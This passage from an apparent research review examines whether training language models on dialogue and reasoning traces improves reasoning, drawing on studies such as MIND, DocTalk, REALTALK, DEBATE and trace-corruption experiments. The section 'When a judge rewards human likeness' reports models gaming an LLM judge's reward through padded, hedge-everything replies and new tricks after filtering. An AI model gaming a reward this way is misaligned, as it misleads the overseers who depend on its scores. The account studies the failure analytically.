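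In the table, plain rewording by the same 70B model didn't help on GSM8K, so clean prose from a strong model isn't enough. The professors' conversations didn't help much either, although they are dialogues. In all the successful types, somebody needs an explanation or has a problem to solve, which leads the rewriter to write out steps that the original page skipped.

A further control would have the same rewriter explain each passage step by step, with no speakers. If the model learned just as much from those explanations, dialogue would only be a good way to get the rewriter to write out the reasoning steps. Without this control, the experiment is stronger evidence for explicit steps than for conversation.

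A comparison by Maini and colleagues suggests that the conversational form adds little on general benchmarks. They trained models on 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text, which was either web pages rewritten as conversational questions and answers or Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories written by a language model. Models with 8 billion parameters averaged 58.4% accuracy with the questions and answers, 58.6% with Cosmopedia, and 56.6% with web text alone. In smaller models, the results for the two synthetic sets were also within half a point of each other. The sets differ in content and in which model wrote them, so the comparison isn't exact, but dialogue shows no clear advantage over monologue. A more varied mixture of rewritten formats did much better than either, at 63.7%.

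### Dialogue that adds almost nothing to the text

*DocTalk* (Lee, Bonab and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating the effect of dialogue's form. It turns Wikipedia articles into conversations between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant's replies are paragraphs copied from the articles.

1. The program picks an article and up to two others connected to it by links.
2. It splits them into paragraphs and shuffles these into a plausible conversation, using a scoring model that estimates how well one paragraph follows another as the assistant's next reply.
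3. A language model writes a question for each paragraph to answer.

Adding questions to the text of articles produced about 730,000 conversations, which average 82 exchanges and 23 switches between articles. Because only the questions are new, the rewriter has little chance to add explanations. Lee and colleagues continued pretraining Mistral 7B on 30 billion tokens, a quarter of them from these conversations, and compared it with a copy trained on the plain articles.

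The conversations helped the model keep track of what had been said. CoQA tests this by asking a series of questions about a passage, such as "Who is she?", that require the model to remember earlier turns. On a score for word overlap with the right answers, the model rose from 0.34 to 0.38. Its answers contained about 60% of the expected words in both cases, but they had fewer extra words, averaging 9.5 words instead of 12.6. The improvement may therefore partly reflect a more concise style. The largest gain, 39%, was on a measure of whether the opening of a reply covered what the user wanted. That result comes from 73 shopping conversations, with a language model as judge.

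The reasoning scores hardly changed. The model trained on dialogue scored 20% on GSM8K, and the one trained on plain articles scored 21%. Their respective scores were 7% and 5% on MATH, 49% and 47% on BIG-Bench Hard (a set of varied reasoning problems), and 53% and 55% on MMLU. Scores did rise on two tests that require combining facts from several documents, from 0.08 to 0.12 and from 0.25 to 0.28. These gains are small and start from low scores, but they are the closest thing to better reasoning in the results. They are consistent with the model having learned to look back over a long text.

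The order of the paragraphs mattered too. With the questions kept but the paragraphs left in their original order, the CoQA score was 0.27, below that of plain Wikipedia, so putting a question before each paragraph didn't help on its own. A version that kept only the first 30 exchanges of each conversation had the best CoQA score, 0.40, and the worst GSM8K score, 12%. Following a conversation and solving a problem are evidently different skills that training can improve separately.

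Together with MIND, these results suggest that dialogue improves reasoning when it adds steps missing from the original text. Rearranging existing text into turns mostly teaches a model to handle turn-taking.

### Recorded talk with children

All the dialogue in MIND and DocTalk is synthetic. For recorded speech, the closest experiments come from research on how children learn language. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, trained two kinds of small model from scratch, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, each with about 125 million parameters. They used five collections of about 29 million words each:

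- transcripts of real talk between children and adults, from an archive called CHILDES
- TinyDialogues, a set of synthetic conversations involving children, written by GPT-4
- film and television subtitles
- Wikipedia
- a mixture of speech, stories and other text from BabyLM, a competition to train models on as little text as a child encounters.

The collections are the same size, so the comparison between kinds of text is fair. But the tests cover grammar and word meaning, not reasoning. One checks whether the model rates a grammatical sentence above a similar ungrammatical one, and the other checks how closely its ratings of word similarity match people's.

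GPT-2 scored about 78% on grammar when trained on either real talk with children or Wikipedia, 81% when trained on subtitles, and 83% when trained on the mixture. On word meanings, its correlation with people's judgements was lowest after training on real talk, at 0.24, compared with 0.32 for Wikipedia and 0.42 for both TinyDialogues and the mixture. RoBERTa did worst on both tests when trained on real talk, and by far the best on grammar when trained on TinyDialogues. Recorded conversation was not especially good training data, at least when most of it was addressed to children between two and five.

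Feng and colleagues also shuffled the utterances within each conversation. This lowered GPT-2's grammar score by about one point when it was trained on real conversation and left the score almost unchanged when it was trained on TinyDialogues. The drop suggests that a model can learn something from the order of utterances that helps even on a test of single sentences. The test could not show whether the model had learned how one remark gives a reason for another.

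Despite the success of TinyDialogues, later research gives reason to doubt that synthetic conversations can replace recordings. Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), in *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, compared TinyDialogues with transcripts of talk at home, in classrooms and between adults. The vocabulary was similar, but the structure differed. In real adult conversation, 38% of utterances were fragments without a predicate, and 25% were complex sentences with at least two predicates. In the synthetic conversations involving fifteen-year-olds, about 1% were fragments and 83% were complex. At every age, synthetic turns were also closer in meaning to the turn before them than real turns were.

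Bunzeck and Padovani suggest that TinyDialogues may do well on benchmarks because its sentences are unnaturally complete, which would make it better for learning grammar but less like real speech. They did not train models to test this. Other BabyLM work does show some advantages of real conversation. Bunzeck and Padovani report that in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues, 2025), small Llama models came closer to the coherence of real conversation when fine-tuned on natural continuations of dialogue than on synthetic ones. They also cite work by Bunzeck and Zarrieß in which models trained on CHILDES could predict expressions that refer to parts of a conversation, such as "that" in "that's not true", while models trained on TinyDialogues could not. These are conversational skills, and a model could have them without being able to follow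 an argument.

Synthetic dialogue can be made more lifelike. After Bunzeck and Padovani fine-tuned a 4B model on a small sample of real transcripts, 39% of the utterances it wrote were fragments, about the same as in real talk with children over three. But realism might remove the full explanations that made MIND useful. MIND's students explain every step because the rewriter has to put all the information in the text. Real speakers can leave things out, as Joan does when she says "Not today" to Tariq, who understands her because he can see the shelf.

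## Fine-tuning experiments on real human conversations

Fine-tuning can show more directly what a particular set of conversations teaches, because researchers can train an existing model further on that set alone and compare it with the base model, the version before this extra training. Three recent experiments do this with conversations that people wrote. In two, people typed messages to each other, and in the third, people composed both sides of each dialogue. The experiments test whether the model can predict what a person will say next or what she will think after a discussion. None uses recorded speech or tests the trained model on new reasoning problems.

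### Three weeks of messages between friends

For *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) paid ten Americans aged 18 to 25 to exchange messages for up to 21 days. Each person had two partners, making ten conversations that averaged about 17,000 tokens each. Participants had to send at least 50 messages a day and chat as friends would about their lives, their interests and popular culture. The messages contain typos and slang such as "dunno". The median wait for a reply was about two minutes, but one wait lasted more than a day. Compared with synthetic dialogues of similar length, the real conversations showed a wider range of emotions and less empathy.

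Because each person had two partners, the researchers could train a model on a person's conversation with one partner and test it on the conversation with the other. They gave the model some of the earlier messages, told it which person to play, and compared its next message with the real one. Two scores measure content, one by overlap in wording and the other by similarity of meaning. Most of the others measure manner, such as whether the model reflected on feelings or asked a follow-up question where the person did.

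| Measure, averaged over speakers | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in wording (higher is better) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Similarity of meaning (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Matches the person on whether to reflect on feelings | 62% | 77% |
| Matches the person on whether to clarify or follow up | 40% | 62% |
| Matches positive, negative or neutral tone | 53% | 59% |
| Matches the emotion | 43% | 46% |
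| Error in level of empathy, on a scale from 0 to 6 (lower is better) | 1.80 | 1.24 |

The changes in manner are statistically significant, but the changes in the two content scores are not. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learned the speaker's style but the content of its messages did not become more like hers.

One would expect the food-bank imitator to behave this way, and even the gains in manner may be shallow. The base model matched people on whether to clarify or follow up only 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing. That could happen if it asked a question in almost every message, as chatbots tend to, while people asked less often. A model could then score better by asking fewer questions, without learning when to ask them.

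The lack of improvement in content is also hard to interpret. What someone tells a friend on Wednesday often depends on what happened to her that day, which a model can't learn from her messages to somebody else. Missing facts like this limit how well any predictor can do, so it would help to know how well a close friend could guess the next message. The training text was also small, since 17,000 tokens is less than an hour and a half of talk, and casual conversation gives people few occasions to argue for anything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can pick up someone's manner from very little text, but it is weak evidence about whether a model could learn reasoning from better material.

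Giving the model more of the earlier conversation did not help much either, and its performance levelled off after about three days' worth. A separate test, without fine-tuning, suggests that models of the time had trouble using long conversations. On questions that required combining facts from several days, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered 52% correctly when it had the whole conversation and 27% when it had only a list of the main events. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of details that connect one event to another. Newer models may use long conversations better, but a developer who condenses transcripts before training could still lose these connections.

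### Predicting opinions after a discussion

The typed discussions in DEBATE are better suited to testing content, because people gave private ratings before and after they talked. Each group of four discussed one of 107 claims, such as "Angels are real" or "Abortion can be justified". Chuang and colleagues chose claims on which earlier surveys had found wide disagreement. Participants explained their first rating, and in each of three rounds they wrote a short public post and then chatted with another member of the group. DEBATE has about 28,000 messages, or roughly ten per person.

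The researchers then had language models play the participants. A model received a person's demographic details, her first private opinion and her reason for it, and the messages she had seen so far. In the easier setting, these were the real messages, and the model had to write the next one. In the harder setting, models played all four people and wrote the whole discussion, so an early mistake could affect everything that followed.

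In the first version of the paper, from October 2025, fine-tuning generally improved the form of the messages but not their content. The researchers trained GPT-4o-mini on discussions of seven claims and tested it on new groups discussing the same claims. With the real messages available, training cut the average difference in length between its messages and people's by about 90%, and overlap in wording rose from 0.11 to 0.15. But similarity of meaning fell from 0.49 to 0.46, and the average distance between the model's stance and the person's rose from 1.11 to 1.14 points on the six-point scale. Llama 3.1 8B worsened more on both measures. There were exceptions. For example, when GPT-4o-mini simulated whole discussions of claims it had not trained on, its distance from people's stances fell from 1.26 to 1.17. The paper nevertheless concluded that fine-tuning taught the models to imitate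 surface form and might harm their grasp of opinions.

The current version finds that fine-tuning does improve stance. It uses three new measures of error:

- **Single-opinion error** is the distance between the model's stance and the person's.
- **Opinion-update error** is the distance between the model's change of stance and the person's.
- **Opinion-convergence error** is the difference between the simulated group and the real one in how much the spread of opinions changed.

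If a participant moves from 5 to 4 during the discussion and the model playing her moves from 5 to 2, the model is off by two points on both her final opinion and her change of opinion. Models that do well on one of these measures tend to do well on the other.

The third error concerns the group. Its spread is the standard deviation (SD) of its members' ratings, and the change in spread is

ΔSD = SD after the discussion − SD before it

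If four people start at 1, 2, 5 and 6 and end at 2, 3, 4 and 5, the standard deviation of their opinions falls from about 2.1 to 1.1, although the average remains 3.5. A negative ΔSD means that the group converged. This measure can reveal when simulated people agree with each other too readily, a fault that is easy to miss in single messages.

In groups that the models had not trained on, the spread of people's private opinions fell by 0.10. When the base version of Llama 3.1 8B played the same groups, the spread fell by 0.34, and after fine-tuning it fell by 0.06. The table gives results for all three models that Chuang and colleagues fine-tuned. In the last column, the claims were also new to the models.

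| Fall in the spread of private opinion | New groups, familiar claims | New groups, new claims |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before and after fine-tuning | 0.34 → 0.06 | 0.47 → 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, before and after fine-tuning | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.67 → 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, before and after fine-tuning | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.62 → 0.20 |

Predictions of individual opinions also improved. Llama's average error on a private opinion fell from 1.81 points to 0.98 for familiar claims, and from 1.82 to 1.04 for new ones. Its average error on public posts fell from 1.59 to 1.14 for familiar claims, and from 1.64 to 1.10 for new ones. The improvement carried over to new claims, which suggests that the model learned something more general than which opinions are common on each subject.

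After fine-tuning, the models still differed considerably from real people. An error of one point on a six-point scale is the difference between "probably agree" and "certainly agree", or between leaning towards agreement and leaning towards disagreement. On new claims, groups simulated by Mistral still converged about two and a half times as much as real groups, and those simulated by Qwen nearly four times as much. Mistral's error in predicting the convergence of public opinion on these claims even rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.81.

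### Why the two versions disagree

In the October version, the model learned from about 2,600 examples on seven claims, while the comparable training set in the current version has about 23,000 messages on all 107 claims. The current version also uses half the learning rate and fewer adjustable parameters for Llama.

The old measure of stance was also rather imprecise. It compared each message from the model with every relevant message the person had written in the same round, including short replies such as "yes i agree". A language model estimated the stance of each message. The new measures compare posts with posts and final ratings with final ratings, so they come much closer to testing whether the model knows what the person thinks.

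The first round of training may also have damaged Llama. After fine-tuning, the share of its messages that were on topic fell from 90% to 60% when it predicted messages for new groups, and from 73% to 38% when it simulated whole discussions. In the current version, about 95% of the fine-tuned model's messages were valid responses. The two versions may use different criteria, but some of the October result probably came from training that went badly. If so, that result was weak evidence about what a model could learn from the discussions. The data, the training and the measures all changed, so comparing the versions cannot show which change mattered most.

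One part of the October result still holds. When Llama is given the real messages and writes the next one, fine-tuning makes its message less similar in meaning to what the person wrote. Similarity rises only when models write the whole discussion, by about 0.04 for public posts. A model can therefore get better at predicting a person's position while its messages become less similar in meaning to the person's own, at least by this measure.

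The researchers also picked the stage of training with the lowest prediction loss on examples from the test set, which gives the fine-tuned models a small unfair advantage. But they had only five stages to choose from for Llama, so this is unlikely to explain an error that fell by nearly half. On new groups discussing familiar claims, all twelve statistical comparisons of the three errors favoured the fine-tuned Llama.

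### Better opinions without better reasons

A model can predict opinions better just by learning that people rarely change them. The base Llama predicted that too many participants would move from the ends of the scale towards the middle. After fine-tuning, it predicted that more of them would stay at the ends, as people do. The model evidently learned from the discussions how stubborn people are, but a model could use that fact without following any argument.

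An example from Chuang and colleagues shows how this might work. A participant certainly disagreed that news organisations report well on government leaders, saying that billionaires own them and profit from division and fear. She kept this view throughout, but when the base model played her, its replies gradually came to support the idea that reforms could overcome corporate control. The fine-tuned model kept producing complaints about billionaires and divisive stories, which were much closer to what she said. However, the prompt contained her initial opinion and reasons, so the model could stay close to her view by repeating them.

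Other results also suggest that including each person's first opinion in the prompt does much to limit simulated groups' drift towards agreement. When the researchers removed each person's first private opinion and first post from the prompt of GPT-4o-mini without fine-tuning, the spread of private opinions fell by 0.59 instead of 0.32. Varying how randomly Llama chose its words did not remove the excessive convergence.

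A much older kind of model ignores arguments altogether. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, each person's new opinion is a weighted average of the group's current opinions:

x_i(new) = Σ_j w_ij x_j

Here x_j is person j's opinion, w_ij is how much weight person i gives it, and each person's weights add up to one. If someone at 2 gives 90% of the weight to her own opinion and 10% to that of a partner at 5, she moves to 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that a formula of this kind can be competitive with language models at predicting stance. The formula uses only numbers, so it is possible to predict stance well without anything resembling an understanding of what people said.

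A harder test would score models only on participants who changed their minds. An even better test would check whether a model's prediction depends on the reasons in the conversation. Suppose a participant moves from 2 to 4 after her partner describes a study of fasting. A tester could replace the study with an equally friendly message that contains no evidence, then compare how far the base and fine-tuned models predict she will move. No one knows how she would have responded to the replacement, but a fine-tuned model that predicts the same movement from either message has probably not learned to follow the argument.

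### When a judge rewards human likeness

If prediction rewards shallow regularities, one alternative is to have another model judge whether a reply means the same as the real one. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary prediction. The researchers used DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 short dialogues that people wrote to resemble everyday conversation, so the "real" replies are lines written for invented speakers. The dialogues average seven or eight turns, and the researchers obtained 76,052 training examples by asking for a prediction after each turn.

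A small model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, was trained in four ways. The reward was either the judge's score or the log-probability of the real reply, and the model either answered directly or first wrote a hidden thought, reasoning that is not part of the reply. Using the log-probability reward without a hidden thought is ordinary fine-tuning.

Two human annotators then compared 100 replies from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. They chose the reply that was more natural and appropriate, or declared a tie. A win rate of 50% would mean they liked the model's replies as much as the real ones.

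| Training | Hidden thought? | Log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | No | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Predict the real reply | No | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Predict the real reply | Yes | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Please the judge | No | −4.4 | 0% |
| Please the judge | Yes | −10.2 | 0% |

The log-probabilities appear to be averages per token. If so, the base model typically gave each token of the real reply a probability of about 3%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 18%, and fine-tuning with hidden thoughts raised it to 29%. Training on the judge's rewards lowered it to about 1% without hidden thoughts and to 0.004% with them.

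The judge, another copy of the same small model, compared each reply with the real one and gave up to one point for similar meaning and up to one for including all the same information. Its scores rose throughout training. By the end, models that wrote thoughts scored about 1.8 out of 2, and those that didn't scored about 1.4. But when people judged the replies, neither kind of model won a single comparison with the real ones.

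This failure occurred even though the judge could see the right answer, because a reply can include that answer along with a great deal else. If Joan's real reply is "Not today", a model that hasn't seen it can write a long speech that sympathises with the man, explains the shortage, and considers both giving him a bag and refusing. The speech will probably include whatever Joan said. Gandhi and colleagues found that the models wrote at great length, repeated details from the conversation, asked needless questions and put alternative replies in brackets. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, the models found others.

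Adding a hidden thought before the answer made the problem worse, presumably because it gave the model more room to work out which answers the judge would rate highly. Thinking before answering therefore doesn't guarantee better predictions of people, since a model uses it to increase whatever the reward measures.

The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that the researchers could not afford to use during training. But even this model had trouble judging some qualities that matter for reasoning. On 50 samples, its scores for whether a reply matched the speaker's intention had a correlation of only 0.34 with people's scores, and its scores for style had a correlation of 0.35. The two qualities that the researchers eventually rewarded had correlations above 0.5. The researchers dropped intention because judges could not score it reliably, although it is closer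 than the other qualities to what the speaker was trying to do. The experiment doesn't show that every judge would fail, but a judge's rising score is not evidence that a model is becoming more like a person.

### Rewarding thoughts that make the real reply more likely

The most successful of the four methods treats the thought as the hidden variable in the formula for unstated reasoning. Nobody has to write the thought or say whether it is a good one. Training goes like this:

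1. The model reads the conversation so far and writes 16 different thoughts, without seeing the real reply.
2. The researchers measure how probable the model finds the real reply after each thought.
3. Training makes a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the average thought, and less likely if it was less probable.
4. Training also makes the real reply itself more probable after each thought, as ordinary fine-tuning would.

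In symbols, the model learns to increase

L = E_z [log p(y | x, z)]

where x is the conversation, y is the real reply, z is a thought that the model writes after reading x, and E_z means the average over such thoughts. Suppose there are two equally likely thoughts, after which the real reply has log-probabilities of −1 and −3. The average is −2, so training favours the first thought and discourages the second. The full formula would average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives about −1.57. L can never be higher than this full log-probability, so raising L pushes up a minimum for the quantity that the researchers really care about.

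This reward is harder to cheat than the judge's. The model gains nothing from a long speech that mentions every possible answer, because it has to give a high probability to the exact words of the real reply. It also can't copy the reply into its thought, because it writes the thought before it sees the reply.

In one example from Gandhi and colleagues, a sick child talks to its mother. In the recorded conversation, she replies that the child has a rash and that she had better take it to the doctor. The model with hidden thoughts replies, "I'll call the doctor. Don't worry. I'll stay home with you today." The ordinary fine-tuned model replies, "Maybe you should go to the doctor", although a parent would need to take the child. The first model's reply seems to better reflect who is talking and what she would want. In another example, someone says that their cat has run away and that they hope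 she will come back. The ordinary fine-tuned model asks where she went, which the conversation had already covered. The model with hidden thoughts says that it is sorry, then adds that it has a cat too and that she is very cute. The researchers regard this as empathy, but it might seem insensitive to someone who has just lost a cat.

Two examples cannot show that the thoughts contain reasoning, and the measured advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is uncertain. With 100 samples, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so the hidden-thought model's lead of 49.75% to 47.25% could easily be chance. Its improvement over the base model's 36.5% is more convincing. Its lead over ordinary fine-tuning in log-probability, −1.24 to −1.72, is large, but its training curve starts at about −2.4, well above the base model's −3.56. Some of that lead may come from how the researchers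 set up the task, including the instructions they refined for it.

The reward also does not distinguish thoughts about reasons from thoughts about style. The thought "She would not send a sick child out alone" makes the mother's reply more probable, but so might "the next line is short, reassuring and begins with a diagnosis". Most replies in DailyDialog are brief and polite, so thoughts about style could be very useful for predicting them. Testing the model with changed facts, such as making the other speaker an adult who can easily go to the doctor without help, would help to tell the two kinds of thought apart.

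Gandhi and colleagues suggest applying the same method to one person's conversations, if there are enough of them. For Joan, it might reward the thought "there are fewer bags than families". But if bags ran short in every recording, it would reward the thought "Joan always says no" just as much.

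## Experiments that separate the form of reasoning from its content

In Gudibande and colleagues' 2023 experiment, small models learned ChatGPT's style but not its accuracy. Two years later, Li and colleagues found that a similar kind of copying did raise accuracy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on 17,000 reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, had written for math and programming problems. Qwen's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%.

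The later experiment doesn't overturn the earlier one, because it started from a much stronger model and trained it on long working as well as answers. But it leaves open which part of the working helped. Several groups have investigated this by altering one part of the training text, then training and testing a new copy of the model. None of them used recorded speech. Most of the text came from language models, some from people who wrote out solutions, and some from a search program.

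### What "form" can mean

These studies use "form", "structure" and "style" to mean different things. Suppose Joan thinks aloud before the food bank opens: "Okay, nine bags, eleven families. Wait, has anyone cancelled? Let me check the list. No. So two go without."

Her tone comes from words like "Okay" and "Wait", which she could leave out without affecting the argument. The structure is the order and purpose of the steps. She states the facts and looks for something that would change them before drawing a conclusion. The content is the information in the steps, including the numbers and the fact that nobody has cancelled.

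Tone is part of conversational form, while structure is closer to reasoning. A habit of checking before concluding would also help the vet with three doses of antivenom, although Joan's numbers would not. But structure isn't enough for reasoning, since a person can say "let me check the list" and reach the same conclusion whatever is on it.

### Damaging one part of a trace at a time

For their main comparison, Li and colleagues used 4,618 mathematical traces with correct answers, generated by another reasoning model, QwQ 32B Preview. They damaged the traces in various ways and trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on each version. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

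| Training traces | What the change damages | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | | 54.2% |
| Intact | | 66.3% |
| Phrases such as "wait" and "but" removed | Tone | 63.0% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | Content | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | Content | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | Content | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | Structure | 56.1% |
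| All steps deleted, leaving only the final worked solution | Structure | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | Structure and content | 44.5% |

The paper reports an average of 56.7% before training, but the four scores in that row average 54.2%. Measured from 54.2%, training on shuffled traces raised the average by about two points, compared with twelve for unshuffled traces.

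Tone seems to matter little. Removing all the marked phrases lowered the average score by 3.3 points, but this may be mostly noise, because removing only a fifth of them lowered it by 4.0. AIME has 30 problems, so one extra mistake there lowers the average by 0.8 points.

Damaging the structure did more harm, and the resulting models resembled the food-bank imitator. After training on shuffled traces, the model began over 92% of its responses with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. After training on traces with two thirds of the steps deleted, it used such words 45 times as often as before and wrote nine times as much, but scored only 53.5%.

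Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. The results for digits support this less well than they first appear to. If 70% of digits are replaced with a random digit from 0 to 9, the probability that the right digit is still in place is

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

while each wrong digit has a probability of only 0.07. The damaged text still favours the right digit by about five to one, although the advantage is smaller in practice because the digits before it may be wrong too. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the text contains no information about the right one. This would explain why accuracy barely moves up to 70% and then collapses. Traces with wrong answers may also contain many correct steps before the mistake.

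The model could also solve 84.8% of the problems in MATH500, the easiest of the four sets, before any of this training, so it didn't have to learn arithmetic from the traces. Content probably matters more in transcripts about things that pretraining covers badly, such as how many families come to Joan's food bank on a Thursday.

### Copying the outline of good reasoning

In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) tried to build good reasoning traces from a description instead of damaging existing ones. They studied about 17,000 successful traces from a reasoning model and found four recurring stages: framing the problem, exploring ways to solve it, checking, and putting the results together. Phrases they call pivots marked the moves between stages. These included "Wait" for a mistake, "Let me check" for a test, "What if" for a new approach, and "Now I see how" for a synthesis.

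They then instructed GPT-4o, a model without special training in long reasoning, to go through the four stages, use the pivots and backtrack as much as possible. They kept only the traces with correct answers, which left 18,242 on mathematics, science, logic and programming. They compared these with the same number of traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Training text | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
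|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4% | 52.8% | 76.8% |
| Questions and answers without traces | 40.6% | 56.2% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o's traces, altered to end in a wrong answer | 48.2% | 62.8% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o's traces | 64.2% | 77.0% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1's traces | 68.4% | 78.2% | 89.0% |

The imitation traces produced most of the gain that the real ones did, at least in the two smaller models. On AIME, they raised Qwen's score from 16.7% to 46.7%, compared with 53.3% for DeepSeek-R1's traces. GPT-4o solved only 16.7% of AIME problems when it followed the same instructions. Since Qwen ended up far ahead of its teacher, the traces probably taught it to write at greater length and try more approaches using mathematics it already knew, rather than only passing on the teacher's mathematics.

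Lippmann and Yang define style more broadly than their paper's title suggests. Their definition includes the length of a trace and how often it backtracks, so in the terms used here, they copied structure as well as tone. GPT-4o also filled the outline with real mathematics, and Lippmann and Yang say they do not claim that style alone improves reasoning. To separate the effect of style from that of the mathematics, they would have needed another set of traces in which GPT-4o explained each solution at the same length without pivots or backtracking.

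Wrong final answers lowered scores more here than in the experiment by Li and colleagues. Llama's score on MATH500 fell by 16 points and Qwen's on AIME fell by 20. Even in the altered traces, the reasoning was correct until the answer, so these results don't show that a model can learn from an argument that is wrong throughout.

### Search records from the wrong maze

A more drastic test replaces the reasoning with text about a different problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond Semantics* with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, where a model had to write a path from start to goal. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge to draw on.

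The traces were records of A\*, a standard search program. A\* gives each square n a score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves from the start and h(n) is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. Suppose the program reaches the square at column 3, row 5 in four moves, and the goal is at column 8, row 7. Then h is 5 + 2 = 7 and f is 11. The program always explores the square with the lowest score next, and it records every square it considers. Software can check each line of such a record against the rules, which is impossible for reasoning in ordinary language.

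Valmeekam and colleagues trained some models on examples that contained a maze, the record of a search through it, and then the correct path. For other models, they replaced each search record with one from a different maze but kept the correct path. The models trained on swapped records did about as well as the others, and better on kinds of maze not seen in training. Both groups did much better than models trained on paths alone.

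Even the models trained on the right records often wrote an invalid search and then a correct path. Reinforcement learning made their paths more accurate without making their searches more valid. The length of a record was also only weakly related to how hard the maze was to solve.

*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) suggests that the swapped records help by giving the model a consistent pattern to fit, whatever the text means. Alternatively, writing a long record may give the network more computation before it outputs a path. Under either explanation, the swapped records improved the answers without containing any reasoning about the problem.

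This seems to conflict with the experiment on Qwen, where steps from other problems lowered accuracy to 44.5%, well below where it started. Two differences may explain the results. Each damaged trace in the Qwen experiment mixed steps from several other problems that contradicted each other, while each swapped search record was still a coherent search of some maze. Qwen could also already solve most of the problems, so training could damage skills it already had. The maze models started with no such skills and could learn from the beginning to ignore the record's content.

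The result suggests that when a model's scores rise after training on discussions, they might have risen just as much if each question had been paired with a discussion of something else. A developer could check this by training one model on the correct pairs and another on mismatched ones, such as Thursday's problem at the food bank with Tuesday's argument, and comparing their scores. However, small models that write coordinates may be a poor guide to how a large pretrained model uses an argument in English.

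### When a person's correct solution teaches less

*Shape of Thought*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that models can learn more from a stronger model's reasoning traces than from solutions written by people, even when every trace ends in a wrong answer. The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were school and competition mathematics, short programs, and Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

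The paper proposes two explanations. The first is that a trace with a wrong answer is often only partly wrong, so a model can still learn from its valid steps. The researchers explored this by training models on increasingly flawed traces and measuring how much the models could tolerate. The second is that text written by a model is closer to what the learning model would write itself, and is therefore easier to learn from. Training on human solutions worked better after a language model paraphrased them, which supports the second explanation, although a paraphraser may also fill in steps that the person skipped, as the rewriting model did in MIND.

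If closeness to a model's usual output matters this much, transcripts could be hard to learn from however good their arguments are. Spoken false starts such as "You just, you" are presumably even further from that output than a written solution. A developer could have a model rewrite the transcripts first, but would then have to check that the rewrites preserved the speakers' arguments.

Training on very short worked solutions can lower a model's accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B Instruct on brief solutions from a public collection, its accuracy fell on all four sets of mathematics problems. On MATH500, it dropped from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on long traces raised it to 89.2%. On AIME, the model trained on short solutions wrote an average of 687 tokens per problem, and the one trained on long traces wrote 15,902. The short solutions, which leave out failed attempts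 as an edited interview might, may have taught the model to answer before it had done enough work.

### Conversation inside a reasoning trace

Long reasoning traces contain questions, objections and changes of mind, as discussions do. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) propose in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that reasoning models work partly by simulating an exchange between different points of view. They had DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ 32B solve 8,262 problems and compared the traces with those of related models that had only ordinary instruction tuning.

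A language model counted four conversational behaviours: asking and answering questions, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling them. On the same problem and after adjusting for length, DeepSeek-R1's trace was 35 percentage points more likely than its counterpart's to contain more than one question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain more than one shift in perspective. These behaviours were more common on harder problems.

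Kim and colleagues used real conversation only to check the judge. They took 1,196 transcripts of Intelligence Squared debates, removed the speakers' names and ran the turns together. The judge matched 82% of the words to the right speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. This suggests that software could partly restore speaker labels to transcripts that lack them, although it would make many mistakes.

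Comparing traces can't show that conversational behaviour causes better answers. To test for a causal effect, Kim and colleagues changed the internal state of a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, while it played Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can be combined to make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

The researchers first used a program that breaks the network's activity into 32,768 patterns, called features. They chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" when they express surprise or realisation. About 66% of the text that activated it was conversational. They then strengthened or weakened the feature at every token:

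h′ = h + s × d

Here h is the list of numbers that represents the network's state at one layer, d is the direction associated with the feature, and s is the strength of the change. The model solved 27.1% of 1,024 problems without any change, 54.8% with s at +10, and 23.8% with s at −10.

Strengthening the feature also increased four habits that are not specific to conversation:

- **Verification:** comparing a result with the target.
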